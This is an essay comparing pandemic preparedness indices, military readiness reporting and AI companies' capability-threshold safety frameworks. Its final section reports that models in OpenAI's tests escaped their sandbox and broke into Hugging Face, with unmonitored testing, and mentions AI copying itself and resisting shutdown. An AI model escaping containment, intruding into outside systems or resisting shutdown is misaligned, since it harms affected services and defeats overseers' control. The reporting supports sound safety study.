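The 2023 study, which covered 183 countries over 2020 and 2021, is the best evidence that preparation worked. After adjusting for income, Ledesma and colleagues found that a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, where the average ratio was 1.79. Before that adjustment, the correlation was −0.39, so the index accounted for about 15% of the variation between countries. The United States had the highest score of any country but only the 41st-lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries.

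The index's makers took part in this study. Three of its eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and one of those three, Jessica Bell, had written the 2021 index report with Jennifer Nuzzo, who was also one of the eight. Their main analysis used estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. They did report that the link between the overall score and mortality disappeared when they used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist* instead, which weakens their case.

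The three sets of estimates differ most where records are poorest. For countries that score below 40, the institute's figures are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two sets rely too heavily on official counts and so miss deaths in badly prepared countries. That may be right, but the institute also has to fill the gaps with a statistical model. If the model predicts more deaths wherever institutions are weak, it will produce some of the link the researchers were looking for. Settling the matter would require better death records from poor countries, which are the least able to supply them.

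A year earlier, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) had reached a different conclusion in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a *Lancet* study of 177 countries up to September 2021. They split the death rate into infections per person and deaths per infection, and adjusted each for factors that governments can't quickly change, such as age, altitude and income. None of the preparedness scores they tried, including the parts of the Joint External Evaluation and the index, was meaningfully linked to either rate.

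Trust predicted infection rates better than the preparedness measures did. Countries whose people trusted their government, and especially one another, had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising trust between citizens to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%. But trust had no link with deaths per infection, and a survey of many countries at one time cannot show that trust came first. Competent governments may also earn more trust and prevent more infections, which would explain the link.

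Both studies used the same institute's estimates, so their disagreement cannot come from the death data. Splitting the death rate into infections and deaths per infection may account for some of it. A country with 10% fewer infections and 10% fewer deaths per infection has 19% fewer deaths, and a 19% difference is easier to detect than either 10% difference. The studies' adjustments probably matter too. The 2024 paper, which adjusted for income but not for altitude or season, did find fewer early infections in countries with higher scores.

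Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, raise the question of whether income explains much of the link between preparedness scores and mortality. They studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which avoids most of the guesswork about deaths but leaves out much of the poor world. Across all the countries, those with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Among advanced economies alone, and among emerging ones alone, the link was weaker and in most years too weak to distinguish from chance. Advanced economies scored about ten points higher on average and had fewer excess deaths, and this difference between the groups produced most of the overall pattern. With so few countries in each group, a modest effect could easily go undetected. Still, the result gives little assurance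 that raising a country's score by ten points would save lives there.

A more persuasive design than a single snapshot would test whether countries whose preparations improved then did better than countries whose preparations had not. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, compared changes over time in 191 countries and concluded that progress had made health systems more resilient. However, resilience in the health service isn't the same as fewer deaths from the virus.

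The studies agree more about which parts of the index matter. In the 2023 study, the risk environment had the strongest link with mortality (−0.59) and was the only category whose link held under all three sets of death estimates. Jang and colleagues also found the risk environment important, along with early detection. The 2019 index had given the risk environment the lowest weight of its six categories. However, Bollyky and colleagues found no link for it.

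In the 2023 study, the indicator for emergency planning had a correlation of −0.27 with mortality, whereas the one for exercising response plans had a correlation of −0.12, which could easily be chance. The weaker correlation does not show that exercises are useless, because the index draws on public sources, which are much more likely to show that a country held an exercise than how well the participants performed.

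### Islands

Geography also complicated the comparisons. In 2024, researchers who separated 49 islands from 145 other countries and territories found that the index worked quite well for the non-islands, where a score five points higher was associated with about 27 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people over two years, after adjusting for income. Among the islands, the overall score had no clear link with deaths. Islands scored slightly lower on average but had less than half the excess mortality of the non-islands.

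Many islands could keep the virus out by closing their borders. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025) reports that, among 36 islands, those that kept the strictest border controls for longer had lower excess mortality. Countries earned no credit in the index for being able to do this, and they scored higher if they had not recently restricted trade or travel because of disease. That rule was sensible if the aim was to stop governments from punishing neighbours that report outbreaks honestly, and it suits most outbreaks, but it was wrong for COVID-19.

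### Does an index have to predict anything?

*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) argues that critics have applied the wrong test. The WHO's self-reports exist to hold governments to their treaty obligations, and its external evaluations exist to find gaps that donors can help to fill. For those purposes, the measures only need to identify capacities that are necessary for a good response, even if not sufficient. Leadership and public trust also matter a great deal, but governments cannot hold one another to account for the quality of their leaders.

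This is a fair description of what the measures are for, but they still need evidence. If a capacity is necessary, countries without it should do badly. Bollyky and colleagues name Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as low scorers that kept both infections and deaths per infection low, and conclude that a high score was neither necessary nor sufficient. Burundi is weak evidence, because the estimates of excess deaths for almost all of sub-Saharan Africa come from models, but the other two are stronger.

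It is fairer to judge each capacity by its own purpose. Laboratories exist to find infections, and in the 2024 paper, countries with fairly high laboratory capacity detected about twice the share of their infections as countries with none. This result supports the argument made by Stoto, who co-authored the paper. But Haider and colleagues found that a good detection score hardly helped a country find its first case sooner. Laboratories seem to have been better for counting infections during an epidemic than for giving early warning of it.

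Stoto and colleagues also cite the strong result for the risk environment as a sign that the index captures social strengths as well as technical ones. They say this effect remains after controlling for the other five categories, but Ledesma and colleagues tested each category separately. Some of the risk environment's apparent effect may therefore come from other things that well-governed countries do well.

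Their argument also doesn't justify an overall score. A ministry that wants to find a gap in its laboratories needs the laboratory results, and its position in a world ranking adds nothing to them. People may also be led to read the ranking as a forecast. Goldschmidt points out that a score could only be valid as a forecast if its makers could foresee what governments would do in a crisis, which he calls a "seemingly quixotic quest".

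### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Britain had the second-highest overall score in 2019 and the highest score for rapid response, at 91.9. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that many people at home and abroad had believed Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world, and had been dangerously mistaken. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

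The government's only pandemic strategy was an influenza plan from 2011, written soon after the 2009 swine flu pandemic. It assumed that nothing would stop the virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead. Officials had given little thought to mass contact tracing, border controls or lockdowns. An index that scores countries on whether they have a plan would give credit for this one despite these gaps.

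Hallett found that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after the outbreaks of SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, and that planners should have considered more than one kind of threat, though she did not expect officials to have named the virus or the year. In the 2017 public risk register, officials estimated that a new infectious disease other than flu would kill up to 100 people in Britain. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000. A forecasting record might not have revealed this failure of foresight, because the planners could have given a perfectly calibrated probability of a flu pandemic every year without considering a severe coronavirus pandemic.

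Preparing for the wrong threat is less damaging if the government can change course. New Zealand's plan was also for influenza, but in March 2020 its government switched from managing the spread of the virus to trying to eliminate it. The country's geographic isolation and a few weeks' warning from other countries helped.

British exercises had exposed some of the weaknesses in time to fix them. Ministers and officials rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016 and learned that the country could not cope with one. Many of the resulting recommendations had not been fully carried out when COVID-19 arrived. The exercise also started in the seventh week of the imaginary pandemic, so nobody had to decide whether to try to contain it.

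The inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published findings. It also recommended that outside experts challenge official assumptions. Exercise Pegasus, which ran from September to November 2025, was the largest the country had held. Ministers, officials and local emergency planners from all four nations worked through how they would respond as a new disease emerged, how they would try to contain it, and how they would limit the harm once it had spread. In the first two phases, they faced the choices that Cygnus had skipped. No exercise of this kind can show whether millions of people would obey an order to stay at home, and the value of Pegasus depends on whether the government acts on the findings this time.

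### What AI planners can borrow

The error in the early COVID-19 comparisons would be easy to repeat with AI. A company that looks hard for misuse of its models will find more of it than one that hardly looks, which may have none to report. A regulator who compares companies by the number of incidents they report will penalise the careful ones unless she also estimates how much misuse each company misses. She could do this by having testers misuse the models and counting how many of the testers each company catches.

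Governments could also borrow the idea of timing each stage of a response. For a stolen AI model, the three intervals might run from the theft to its discovery, from discovery to a call to the government, and from that call to the first protective measures. Officials could time them in minor incidents and surprise drills, but they should not copy the seven-day targets. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about fivefold in a week, which investigators can still contain. Starting from one copy, a program that doubled every hour would have more than 16 million copies after a day if nothing limited it. Shortages of computing power would slow it long before then, but some AI incidents would still require targets of hours or minutes.

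Britain's experience is a reason to rehearse more than one kind of AI emergency. An agency that practises only for a cyberattack by criminals may assume that there is an attacker to arrest and that the company's own monitoring works. Both assumptions could be wrong if a model were acting on its own. An examiner can look for such assumptions without knowing which emergency will come. She can also ask whether the official with the power to shut a model down has ever given the order in a drill, which partly addresses Baum's complaint that leaders don't use the capacity they have. Outsiders' grades of AI companies rest largely on published policies, so they share the index's weakness on this point.

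Other lessons don't transfer to AI. Researchers had data on deaths from one virus in more than 170 countries over two years, and they still disagree about whether the index worked. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their incidents differ. With five companies, a correlation between readiness scores and outcomes would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, while Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation with a magnitude of 0.39. Nobody will be able to validate a readiness index for AI companies by correlating scores with outcomes, so its makers will have to test the individual safeguards directly.

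No country can isolate itself from a model that anyone can download, although it could still restrict access to services run from abroad. Publishing a government's weaknesses is also riskier for AI than for pandemics, because hackers can use the information. An AI readiness measure built entirely from public sources would either leave out the most important facts or help attackers, so inspectors would need confidential access.

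Health planners also know much more than AI planners about how well their protective measures work. Isolation, protective equipment and vaccines have worked against many diseases, so a ministry that stocks masks has good reason to expect them to help somewhat even against an unfamiliar virus. Nobody has had to contain a highly capable AI system that was spreading between computers against its operators' wishes, so an index could give full marks to measures against that danger that have worked only in tests.

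## How armed forces measure readiness

Armed forces also pay for preparations they may never use. A brigade can train for decades without fighting, but its government still needs to know whether it could fight. In *Military Readiness* (1995), the American political scientist Richard Betts argues that the word "ready" means little until somebody specifies when, for what, and with what forces.

A ranking of forces by readiness can reverse depending on what they must be ready for. The US Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy fly different versions of the F-35 fighter. Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues* gives figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In the 2025 financial year, 28.5% of the Air Force's F-35s could fly all their missions, nearly double the rate for the other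 two versions. But only 38.6% could fly at least one mission, compared with roughly 54% to 64% for the others.

The answer to "for when" determines how to spend the budget. Betts distinguishes operational readiness, the ability to fight immediately, from structural readiness, the number of organised units that could fight after time to gear up. Both are vital, but they compete for the same money. Suppose a fully staffed and trained brigade costs $200 million a year, while a skeleton brigade that needs six months to fill its ranks and train costs $80 million. An army with $800 million could choose any of these mixes:

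| Full brigades | Skeleton brigades | Can fight this week | Can fight in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Only the first army can fight a sudden war that would take three brigades. If a war would take six brigades and the army can count on half a year's warning, only the first army is too small.

The two kinds of readiness conflict in other ways too. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Military Readiness* points out that exercises leave equipment in need of repair, while a force that keeps its equipment in storage cannot train on it.

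Task Force Smith, an American unit that North Korean troops routed in the first days of the Korean War, is a cautionary tale about neglecting operational readiness. The Cato Institute argues that poor readiness was only one of many causes of the defeat, and perhaps not the most important. It says the case may even support keeping some units less ready than others.

### How a unit gets its rating

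US military units that might have to fight report an overall readiness rating, the C-level, using the method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Force Readiness Reporting* (2011). A C-1 unit has the resources and training for its full wartime mission, and a C-2 unit for most of it. A C-3 unit can do many parts of the mission but would be more vulnerable in many situations. A C-4 unit needs more resources or training before it can undertake the mission. A C-5 unit, such as a ship in overhaul, is out of action for a planned reason.

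Each unit first rates itself from 1 to 4 in four areas: personnel, equipment on hand, equipment condition and training. The table applies the official thresholds to an imaginary company of army engineers that builds bridges.

| Measure | Minimum for level 1 / 2 / 3 | The company | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All personnel available | 90% / 80% / 70% | 108 of 120 (90%) | 1 |
| Critical specialists available | 85% / 75% / 65% | 14 of 20 (70%) | 3 |
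| Essential equipment on hand | 90% / 80% / 65% | 38 of 40 (95%) | 1 |
| Support equipment on hand | 90% / 80% / 65% | 50 of 60 (83%) | 2 |
| Essential equipment working | 90% / 70% / 60% | 30 of 38 (79%) | 2 |
| Support equipment working | 90% / 70% / 60% | 46 of 50 (92%) | 1 |
| Crews trained and available | 85% / 70% / 55% | 9 of 12 (75%) | 2 |

The worse result counts within each area, so the company scores 3 for personnel and 2 for everything else. The worst area then sets the overall rating, which is C-3. (The Navy applies this rule slightly more leniently.) Averaging the four areas would give 2.25 and hide the shortage of specialists, just as averaging hid weak categories in the health indices.

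But the rule also has drawbacks. If one more specialist arrives, the company reaches 75% and rises to C-2. If instead two of its trained crews miss a required exercise, only 7 of 12 (58%) still count as trained. Training falls to level 3, but the overall rating stays the same. The levels are also coarse. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2003) found that the Defense Department based its ratings on bands at least ten percentage points wide and often did not give the precise figures to anyone outside the department.

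A commander may not alter the rating for any one area, but she may raise or lower the overall C-level if she states her reason. The engineers' commander, for example, might raise it because two of her soldiers can do a specialist's job although they never formally qualified. This discretion lets her account for things the percentages miss, such as morale or a recent change of key staff, but it also lets her make the unit look better than it is. Officers above her may add comments to her report but may not change the rating.

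Newer rules limit that discretion. The U.S. Space Force's *Readiness Reporting* (2026), issued in August, requires a general's approval for any change to a C-level. A commander who thinks a poor rating in one area is misleading may not ask for a C-level above the lowest rating in the other three. Under these rules the engineers could reach C-2 but not C-1. The Space Force also forbids superiors to use readiness reports to appraise a unit's commander, which removes one reason to inflate the reports.

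### Reporting by task

The C-level mostly measures what a unit has. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that it does not by itself predict how the unit would perform in combat. The Defense Readiness Reporting System therefore added a second report, based on what the unit can do. Each unit lists its essential tasks, the conditions it expects and the standards it must meet. For the engineers, one task might be to bridge a 60-metre river at night within four hours.

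The commander answers "yes", "qualified yes" or "no" for each task. A "yes" should reflect performance the unit has demonstrated in training or operations, so it is a closer measure of tested readiness than a count of trucks. If the unit misses any standard for a task, the software suggests "no".

Suppose the engineers can clear mines and repair roads but cannot build the bridge in time without more specialists. Their single C-3 rating suggests middling readiness but doesn't show which tasks they are ready for, as the task report does. A general who needs to cross a river learns much more from the "no" beside bridge building than from the rating, and one who needs a road repaired can use the company today.

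Much of the assessment still depends on the commander's judgment. Under the 2011 rules, a commander with a "no" on her list decides whether the unit could accomplish its mission anyway and, if so, must explain how. In the Space Force, a "no" on the list makes "no" the default rating for the whole mission, but the commander can overrule it. When nobody can observe a unit meeting a standard, the commander may rely on military experience instead.

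Ratings of separate units also do not show whether the whole force is ready. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an official report which found that unit-level reporting failed to convey the readiness of key space capabilities. War on the Rocks' *The Chickens Are Ready to Eat* criticizes service chiefs for citing the number of C-1 units alongside their assessments of a war with Russia or China. Such a war would also depend on transport, munitions and fuel, which the unit ratings leave out.

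### What auditors found

Auditors have repeatedly found that the reports are unreliable. The Defense Department's inspector general examined ten Marine Corps aircraft squadrons and found that nine commanders had misreported how many aircraft were ready, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Marine Aviation Commanders Failing To Report Accurate Readiness Rates*. In 2011 GAO found that the Army was telling units just back from deployment to report a set readiness level instead of assessing their actual one. It also found that 49% of Marine Corps reports over about eight months were late.

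More recent problems concern the data behind the ratings. Maurer (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in GAO's March testimony, *Military Readiness*, that the Navy's crew data were too unreliable to show its gaps in skill and experience accurately. The Navy also did not track how many of a ship's assigned sailors were unavailable for duty, for instance because they were temporarily on another ship. In a GAO survey, 63% of ships' executive officers said it was moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs at sea with the sailors they had.

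Some readiness reports are inflated, but the services also record many of their own shortfalls. Maurer reported that the Army's Chinook helicopter missed its availability goal in every year from 2015 to 2024. The Air Force's C-130J transport plane met its goal in one of those ten years and the B-2 bomber in four. Minadeo and Wilson (2025) reported in *No Army ground vehicles met service's readiness standard in FY-24, GAO finds* that none of the Army ground vehicles GAO reviewed met the service's goal in the 2024 financial year. Units probably find it harder to exaggerate the number of working helicopters than the quality of their training, though the Marine squadrons got even that number wrong.

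Accurate figures do not fix anything by themselves. The department generally agreed with the nearly 200 recommendations in the reports that Maurer summarised, but had yet to act on more than 150 of them.

### Reported ships and real ships

The US government owns a reserve fleet of cargo ships to carry the Army's equipment to a distant war, and pays contractors to maintain it. The fleet's reported readiness can be compared with its tested readiness. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Surge Sealift Readiness Reporting* (2020) covered 50 ships over two years and found that the Military Sealift Command had inaccurately reported the readiness of the 15 it managed. The Command relied on the contractors' own reports and had no procedure for checking them against inspection results.

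The Maritime Administration, a civilian agency, managed the other 35 ships and used different definitions. In April 2018, inspectors found a fault on one of its ships that would have made the ship unavailable under the military's criteria, but the agency listed it as available for 99 days. Because the definitions differed, military planners could receive a misleading total even if both agencies reported honestly.

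In September 2019 the U.S. military ordered 33 sealift ships to sea without notice. The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019) reports that 27 of them (82%) were ready to sail within five days, just above the target of 80%. But six of the 27 had faults that would have delayed a mission, so only 21 ships (64%) were fit for immediate use. An official could truthfully report that the fleet had met its target without mentioning these faults.

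Earlier tests had gone somewhat better. The War Zone's *Pentagon Orders Sudden Deployment Drill Of Unprecedented Size For Its Sealift Ships* cites a RAND study of 127 attempts to activate ships between 2010 and 2018, of which 10% failed. The failure rate in 2019 was 18% by the five-day measure. With so few ships, that difference could be chance, and the two counts may define failure differently. The drop from 82% to 64% within a single exercise is a stronger finding because it came from applying a stricter standard to the same ships.

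The Navy already planned to renew the fleet by extending the lives of 31 ships and buying an estimated 26 used ones. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that by February 2025, seven years into the work, the Navy had extended the lives of six ships and bought seven. Like Britain's pandemic exercises, the test exposed weaknesses much faster than anyone fixed them.

Warning a crew about an inspection makes the result less informative. The US Navy's inspection board used to announce its visits, which gave sailors time to borrow parts from other ships and make temporary repairs. Ships consistently scored well, but the Navy came to realise that the scores did not reflect the fleet's true condition, according to Defense News' *US Navy’s aging surface fleet struggles to keep ships up to spec*. Since January 2020 the law has required inspections with minimal notice. It also calls for one every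 three years if practicable, according to the Board of Inspection and Survey's *INSURV Annual Report For 2021* (2022). The board has too few inspectors to meet that schedule. CDR Salamander's *2023 INSURV Report, finally in 1QFY2025* quotes the board's estimate that the average gap between inspections is about 4.7 years, long enough for a ship's condition and most of its crew to change.

### Planning without naming the enemy

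An accurate readiness report can still describe a force built for the wrong war. In the 1990s the US sized its forces mainly for two regional wars at about the same time, and planners usually imagined Iraq and North Korea as the enemies. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning* (2002), Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, proposed that planners list what a force may have to do, such as stop an armoured invasion or move troops across an ocean, instead of designing it to beat one predicted enemy. As in robust decision making, they then test each possible force against many versions of each task, varying the warning time, the enemy's strength, the help from allies and the bases available.

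Suppose two forces cost the same. A heavy tank force, stationed where planners expect the next war, would win there 90% of the time but would win a war anywhere else only 10% of the time. A lighter force with its own transport would win 60% of the time in either case. If p is the probability that the war comes where planners expect it, the tank force is better only when

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) > 0.6, which means p > 62.5%.

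Danzig argues that long-range defence predictions are consistently wrong, which is a reason to doubt that planners can often be so confident. But the choice of force still depends on a rough forecast. If the enemy's army were already massing at the expected border, the tank force would be the right choice.

Critics of capability-based planning say it can justify any purchase, because if planners don't have to name an enemy, someone can always imagine a war in which a favourite weapon would be useful. Davis tried to prevent this by including a limited budget in the definition, so that planners must show what they would give up.

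American practice shows what can happen when the people who state military needs do not have to work within a budget. War on the Rocks' *Get Real on Military Readiness* describes a system in which commanders requested forces through six regional and three functional plans. They considered what their operations required but not what the country could afford, which produced nine different sets of answers to Betts's questions. The critics are right about this kind of planning. A budget is a good defence against their objection only if a reviewer can also see which alternatives the planners rejected and how those performed in the same tests.

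### Israel's warnings in 1973

Even a flexible and well-equipped force is of little use if it moves too late. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), Betts argued that surprise attacks usually succeed despite warnings because the victim's leaders do not act on them in time. They wait for ambiguous reports to become clear, fear that mobilising will provoke the enemy, and remember earlier false alarms.

Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel on 6 October 1973 is a good test of this argument, because an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, examined what the Israelis knew and did. Israel kept a small regular army and relied on reservists, who took about two days to mobilise. It had good structural readiness but much less operational readiness, so its defence depended on early warning.

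| | Military intelligence's forecast | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1973 | War unlikely | The chief of staff raised the army's alert anyway | No war |
| Early October 1973 | War unlikely | A high alert for regular troops on 5 October, but no general call-up until the next morning | War on 6 October |

King Hussein of Jordan had privately warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, in late September, and the Egyptian and Syrian armies were massing at the front. Israeli military intelligence explained away much of this evidence because its analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could threaten Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not attack alone.

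Early on 6 October a trusted Egyptian source convinced Israel's leaders that war would begin that day. They then spent several hours discussing how many reservists to call up. Meir approved a large mobilisation but rejected a first strike, partly because she feared losing American support. The attack began at about two in the afternoon, before most reservists could reach the front.

The case supports only part of Betts's argument. The warnings existed, and the leaders lost valuable hours, but for most of the preceding week they were following their official forecasters, who told them war was unlikely. The commission judged the forecasting and the response separately. It blamed the head of military intelligence for the assessment, and it blamed the chief of staff, David Elazar, partly because he had not sought a partial call-up earlier in the week, when enemy forces were already in place.

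One response in the days before the war did not depend on a correct forecast. The general in charge of the northern front was worried by how few tanks he had, so Israel sent him part of another armoured brigade, although its analysts still doubted that war was coming. This more than doubled the number of tanks on the Golan Heights, to about 177. They were still heavily outnumbered but helped to hold the heights until reservists arrived.

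### Two verdicts instead of one

A forecaster who says "unlikely" gives a responder little help in deciding whether to act. Suppose calling up reservists would cost Israel $20 million and being attacked without them would cost $2 billion. The cost-loss ratio is 1%, so the leaders should call up reservists if "unlikely" means a 5% chance of attack, but not if it means 0.5%. The forecaster is responsible for giving a number that fits the evidence, and the leaders are responsible for asking for one and acting on it.

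If the chance of war were 5%, 19 call-ups out of 20 would be followed by no war, and anyone who judged the decisions by results would criticise nearly all of them. In the same way, the quiet summer of 1973 made the May alert look wasteful and the intelligence chief look wise, which probably made it harder to order another alert in October. But Israel could not have called up its reservists every month, because they were also much of its workforce, so a decision to call them up should account for the economic cost of repeated alarms.

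Separate verdicts would also suit a government in which an AI security institute estimates dangers and an emergency agency acts on them. Suppose the agency has agreed to warn hospitals whenever the institute puts the chance that thieves have copied a dangerous model above 2%. If the institute estimates 5% and the agency issues no warning, the agency has failed, even if nobody stole anything. If the institute estimates 0.1% after overlooking clear signs of a break-in, the agency follows the rule by not warning hospitals, and the institute is at fault.

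## How AI companies tie safeguards to model capabilities

Leading AI companies have written rules for themselves that apply once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which some laws now require. By contrast, an agency that warns hospitals whenever the risk of a stolen model passes 2% must first estimate that risk.

A company starts with a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability in a model. For this harm, the threshold might be the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a known weapon. The company tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, the company must put suitable safeguards in place before releasing it.

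Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called these rules "if-then commitments" in a 2024 essay, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He argued that people who disagree about whether or when a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who expects the ability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2045 can make the same promise, and the second person expects the promise to be very little burden for many years. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frameworks in 2023, so Karnofsky was arguing for an existing practice.

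His argument explains why people with different timelines can make the promise, but keeping it is harder. Safeguards take time to build, and a company that expects the ability in 2045 has little reason to start now. If the ability arrives in 2027, the company must either stop and wait for its safeguards or break its promise.

### Three companies' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds. A model with High ability makes an existing kind of danger significantly worse, and one with Critical ability creates a danger with no ready precedent. These are the levels for cyberattacks:

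| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important software flaws | Secure the model during development and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve |

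OpenAI runs automated tests on each model the framework covers and can ask experts to investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 as version 3.0. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately what it thinks every leading developer should do. The two lists can differ a great deal. For AI that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to cover more of the ways people might use AI for this. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument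 that even a well-funded group could not misuse or steal the model, which would probably take much tighter security.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must also approve. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

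Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Its tests have alert levels low enough to give warning before a model reaches a threshold. When a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's governance bodies review the safety case before the model's release.

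Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed rules. It no longer specifies in detail which test results will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will then be enough, because it thinks AI is developing too quickly for anyone to know. Instead, it recommends that companies make a strong argument that their models are safe. That is reasonable if the details are unknowable, but it makes a broken promise harder to spot. As Anthropic acknowledges, two companies may have very different ideas of a good argument.

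### Where the forecasts remain

Under these frameworks, a company can promise safeguards without predicting when a model will reach a threshold. But it still needs forecasts to decide which harms the safeguards should cover, how early to give warning, and when to start building them.

OpenAI sets thresholds only for harms that meet five tests. The harm must be plausible, severe, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It must also be something people could not already cause without advanced AI, and there must be a way to measure the relevant ability. In 2025 OpenAI decided that AI's ability to copy itself and resist being shut down was not yet understood well enough to have a threshold, so it listed this ability for further research. That decision was partly a forecast that the danger could be dealt with later.

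The margin between the alarm and the threshold is a forecast of how fast AI will improve. Suppose a company thinks models become dangerous when their 50% time horizon on METR's tasks reaches 40 hours. Its safeguard takes six months to build. If the horizon doubles every d months, the company must start building when it reaches

40 / 2^(6/d) hours.

Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the alarm would be set at about 22 hours. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it should be set at about 13 hours. If a company assumed the old pace but horizons grew at the recent one, its models would reach the threshold three months after the alarm, with the safeguard half built.

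Anthropic's first policy required a margin of this kind, based on a sixfold increase in the scale of training. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods (Anthropic, 2026). It relied on rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal at the time but said that it might need proper predictions later.

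A company also has to predict how long its own safety work will take. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. Its target date was 1 January 2027, and it described its confidence as moderate. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. A company that publishes enough of these targets will build up a forecasting record on how long its safety work takes, although it also chooses how hard the targets are.

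OpenAI made its most useful planning forecast on 10 December 2025, after its models' score on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach High. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

OpenAI could decide to prepare without knowing which model would reach High. It only had to judge that the next one might, and that preparing too early would be a smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous model without protection. The decision would have been sensible on the evidence of December 2025 even if no model had reached High until 2027. But it did depend on a rough timeline, because the same assumption would have made little sense in 2022.

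### From the Hugging Face incident to Astra

During tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes this breach as one of a string of incidents that every major AI company reported. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) counts at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered.

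Testers have good reason to lower safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack anything will look harmless even if it is skilled at hacking. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that rarely refuses. This can make the test itself dangerous, so testers depend on the sandbox and on monitoring.

Nobody was monitoring the OpenAI model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had based its decision about whether to use a safeguard on an inaccurate forecast.

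After the incident, OpenAI immediately paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It resumed each kind of work once it judged the controls adequate. At a security conference in early August, its staff said they were slowing tests while they improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

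A second warning, about a different model, came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a leading company slowing work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

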